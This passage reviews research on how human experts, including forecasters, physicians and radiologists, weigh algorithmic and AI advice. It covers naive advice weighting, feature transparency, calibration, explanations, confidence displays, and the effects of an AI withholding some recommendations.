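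An expert's concern for her reputation is a harder reason to defend for discounting algorithmic advice. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models workers who forecast using their own information and an algorithm's signal. Whether a worker follows the algorithm reveals something about her ability, and this alone can produce algorithm aversion. A forecaster who always agrees with the algorithm seems to have nothing to add, so she may override it to look skilled. Overriding it could be sensible for her career, but it gives her employer worse forecasts.

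### Why one weight for every case is a mistake

Suppose an expert has useful private information in half of her cases. Her typical error is 10 in those cases and the AI's is 20. In the other half the figures are reversed, and the errors are independent throughout.

| How she uses the advice | Typical error over all cases |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 15.8 |
| Weight of 0.2 every time | 13.0 |
| Weight of 0.5 every time | 11.2 |
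| Weight of 0.2 when she has private information, 0.8 when she doesn't | 8.9 |

Her private information justifies a weight of 0.2 only in the cases where she has it. The policies in the last two rows have the same average weight, but the selective one is much more accurate.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend toward what they call naïve advice weighting. A person who does this averages her own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not she knows something useful that the algorithm lacks.

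For example, suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, and the manager knows that a festival will add 30. The best forecast is 130. Without the festival she would predict 90, which is less accurate than the algorithm's forecast, so with it she predicts 120. If she averages the two forecasts equally, she gets 110, only 10 more than the algorithm's forecast, although she knows the festival will add 30. In a week without a festival, she averages her 90 with the algorithm's 100 and gets 95, which is less accurate than the algorithm alone. She relies on the algorithm too much when she has private information and too little when she doesn't.

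In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. They confirmed that people tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight and found that this increased prediction error by 20–61%.

Their second experiment tested feature transparency, their term for showing people what information the algorithm uses, but not necessarily how it uses it. This reduced prediction error by 25%. With feature transparency, the manager in the example could see that the algorithm didn't use information about festivals, so she would know which part of her knowledge its prediction didn't already include.

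A third experiment tested an intervention to stop participants from averaging at all. It encouraged them to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, and it reduced error by 34%. With this method, the manager would start from 100, add 30 for the festival and add nothing in an ordinary week.

These results are about errors in predicting demand, and Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test doctors or judges. Still, the remedy addresses the right problem, because it helps people see when they have grounds to disagree with the algorithm rather than making them trust it more or less in general. The better bail judges seem to have recognized such cases by using information their algorithm lacked.

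### Discounting without a good reason

People also discount information when they have no reason to doubt it. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people draw balls from an urn and learn from each other's draws. In an experiment with 292 adults, participants gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched (p = 0.04). Distrust can't explain much of this discount, since they saw the draws themselves.

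Overconfidence could explain why people discount AI advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people who checked facts with AI predictions responded too little to them, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and to a lesser extent because they underestimated the AI. If experts are similar, advertising an AI's accuracy addresses only the smaller cause.

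### How physicians check themselves and the AI

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020) asked physicians to think aloud while deciding whether to accept an AI's advice. The main group was 47 novices, either medical students or doctors in their first year of practice. They judged from CT scans whether patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease.

Each novice diagnosed one patient without advice, one with correct advice and one with incorrect advice. The researchers said the AI was 90% accurate. The scan and a table of lung measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so a physician who checked them could catch the incorrect advice.

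The novices were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. Eight of them started with a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, and 36 started with a right diagnosis when the AI was wrong. If everyone kept a diagnosis that the AI confirmed, four of the eight followed right advice (50%) and 12 of the 36 followed wrong advice (33%). The first percentage is based on only eight people, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

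Jussupow and colleagues separate two kinds of monitoring. In self-monitoring, a physician assesses her own reasoning, and in system-monitoring she assesses the AI's. She can do either by consulting a general belief, such as that she is no expert on this disease or that the AI has learned from a huge database, or by looking again at the evidence. When the AI contradicted them, the physicians reacted in one of these ways:

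| Reaction | What the physician examines | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI, or defers to it | Only her general confidence in herself and in the AI | Rejects right and wrong advice alike, or accepts both |
| Justifies her own diagnosis | The evidence she has already used | Tends to reject both |
| Finds support for the AI's answer, or explains it away | Possible reasons for the AI's answer | Tends to accept both, or to reject both |
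| Actively considers both | Her own reasoning and the AI's | Can accept right advice and reject wrong advice |

One physician who received wrong advice noticed a lung-density value that seemed out of line with the others and decided that it had misled the AI. The value was fine, so she had rejected the wrong advice for a mistaken reason, and she could have dismissed correct advice just as easily. Physicians who dismissed advice this way were about as confident in their decisions as those who actively considered both sides, so confidence is a poor guide to whether a physician has checked the advice properly.

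Jussupow and colleagues also tested 12 radiologists with an average of nine years' experience. The radiologists ignored contradictory advice more often than the novices did, even when it was right. When the advice was wrong, they re-examined the evidence more than the novices did, but they also more often settled on a diagnosis that accommodated the AI's answer. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the novices', though a sample of 12 is too small to rule out a large difference.

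### Radiologists who know how accurate they are

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined how well all 227 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment judged their own accuracy. A radiologist who reports a 10% chance of disease is 90% confident that there is none. Martin compared each radiologist's average confidence when working without AI to the share of those judgements that matched the expert panel. A radiologist was better calibrated if the gap between the two was smaller.

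On average, AI raised the share of correct judgements from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more (p = 0.026), a small difference but nearly as large as the average gain. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 points more (p = 0.005).

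Martin measured both traits on different patients from those used to measure the gain, to avoid the statistical illusion that affects such comparisons. The accuracy result was weaker without the adjustment for calibration (p = 0.052), which may be one reason the earlier analysis of 140 of these radiologists found that skill did not reliably predict who benefited.

The calibration result is fragile. It was no longer significant when every radiologist counted equally (p = 0.054), in the largest of the three groups alone (p = 0.174), or with a finer measure that compares confidence with accuracy in ten bands (p = 0.238), although the direction was the same each time. These are also only associations, so they don't show that teaching radiologists about their own accuracy would help.

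A well-calibrated radiologist may gain more from advice because she is less likely to keep her own answers out of overconfidence. But Martin's measure doesn't show that she knows which of her answers are wrong. A radiologist who is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time gets a perfect score, even though she is just as confident when she is wrong. The extra gain could therefore come from a better threshold for accepting advice, even if she is no better at telling right advice from wrong.

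### Explanations and the order of advice

Wolczynski and colleagues, citing a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, write that relying on AI too little or too much undermines the value of its advice. A remedy that only moves the threshold for accepting advice reduces one problem and worsens the other.

Explanations mostly seem to change how readily people accept advice, whether it is right or wrong, as the detailed verdicts on used cars did. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning was no better than a plain answer at helping radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues tested their arrows only with correct advice, so their study doesn't show whether arrows help people reject wrong advice.

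Feature transparency may work better than a justification because it shows an expert what the AI has and hasn't seen, which she can compare with her own information whatever the AI concludes. A justification supports a particular answer, and it can be as persuasive for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one.

Asking experts to commit to their own judgement first seems to move the threshold the other way. Jussupow and colleagues repeated their experiment with 21 more novices, who saw the AI's advice only after the scan and the measurements. Eight of the 12 radiologists also did this version. Fewer physicians based their diagnosis on the AI's answer, but many more ignored the AI when it contradicted them. The new novices' accuracy did not differ significantly from the first group's, whether the advice was right or wrong. The samples were small, but the results show no sign that seeing the advice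 later made anyone more selective.

Forming a first judgement is still useful, because without one an expert may never notice that she disagrees with the AI. But she also has to examine the disagreement, which many of these physicians didn't do.

### Confidence displays and feedback

Showing people an AI's confidence in each answer could widen the gap between how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice, provided the AI is less confident when it is wrong and people respond to the difference. But people often respond badly. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) starts from the intuition that people can't use accurate confidence figures correctly, and proposes adjusting the figures to suit how people react.

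The chest X-ray experiment shows how large such an adjustment might have to be. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. To make them respond as if the evidence were 3 to 1 in favour of disease, a designer would have to display it as about 68 to 1. A radiologist who took that number literally would make serious mistakes, and others might stop believing the display if they discovered the exaggeration. The adjustment also wouldn't correct the radiologists' neglect of the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

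A traffic-light signal beside the advice is simpler. Physicians in Pakistan scored higher with one, but their overall scores don't show whether they became more selective.

One kind of feedback is a summary, such as "the AI was right on nine of your last ten cases", from which an expert can learn how much to trust the AI in general. This can correct a badly chosen threshold, as in the example of the doctor with no local record, but she can't use it to work out which recommendation to reject. Summaries of this kind did not visibly help the prostate radiologists.

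Feedback on individual cases could teach experts to recognize the AI's mistakes, but doctors seldom get feedback as quickly as Go players do, and physicians trusted useless labels even when they saw results immediately. The findings on calibration and overconfidence suggest that feedback about experts' own errors may be more promising, but neither Martin nor the fact-checking researchers tested it.

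### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

Wolczynski and colleagues tested a different remedy in an experiment posted in October 2026. They analysed responses from 455 people recruited online, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Each decision had four or five options, of which two were good. Participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

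The experiment compared an AI that always gave advice with one that withheld it on two of the middle four decisions. Participants had read that the second AI gave recommendations when it judged them useful, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random. Both AIs recommended a good option whenever they gave advice, and both advised everyone on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured acceptance.

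| Accepted the advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of withholding differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016). The "experts" were the participants whose self-rated financial skill was in the top 30% of the sample. They were not necessarily professionals or especially good at the task, and participants' actual accuracy did not predict how withholding affected them.

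Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised. It went from 60.6% to 67.2% when the AI sometimes withheld advice. The fall was only marginally significant (p = 0.082), but it can't be a reaction to bad advice, because the AI gave none.

Wolczynski and colleagues think the self-rated experts grew tired of reconciling the AI's recommendations with their own views. These participants reported about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice. But in the researchers' analysis, the reduced burden accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed. The researchers also measured burden after the decisions, so its role remains uncertain.

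The experiment can't show whether withholding advice makes people more selective, because no participant saw wrong advice. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that the extra acceptance among self-rated experts was larger when their first answer was wrong than when it was good. But the two estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference, and switching from one good option to another did no harm. The safest reading is that withholding some advice lowered the self-rated experts' threshold for accepting advice, or kept it from rising.

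### Withholding advice that is likely to be wrong

Outside an experiment, a designer would make the AI withhold advice when it was unsure. This could raise accuracy even if users became no more selective. In the earlier example, the AI was right in 70 of 100 disagreements, and the selective expert followed 60 of its 70 right recommendations and 6 of its 30 wrong ones. If the AI withheld 20 of the wrong recommendations and 10 of the right ones, and she followed the rest at the same rates as before, she would follow about 51 of the remaining 60 right recommendations and 2 of the remaining 10 wrong ones. She would keep her own right answer in the other 28 cases where the AI is wrong, for a total of about 79 right answers.

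| Correct out of 100 | All advice shown | 30 recommendations withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Selective expert | 84 | 79 |
| Blanket discounter | 42 | 45 |
| Blanket accepter | 66 | 75 |

The blanket accepter still can't tell right advice from wrong, but she now does better than the AI's own 70 because the AI has done some of the selecting for her. The selective expert does worse, because she was already rejecting most of the wrong advice and has now lost ten right recommendations. Whether a hospital should withhold uncertain advice therefore depends on how selective its doctors are.

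Some researchers would go further and remove people from the cases where the AI is confident. In the fact-checking task, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy was to automate those cases and give the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about radiologists, but calculated that many more patients should have a radiologist working with AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own.
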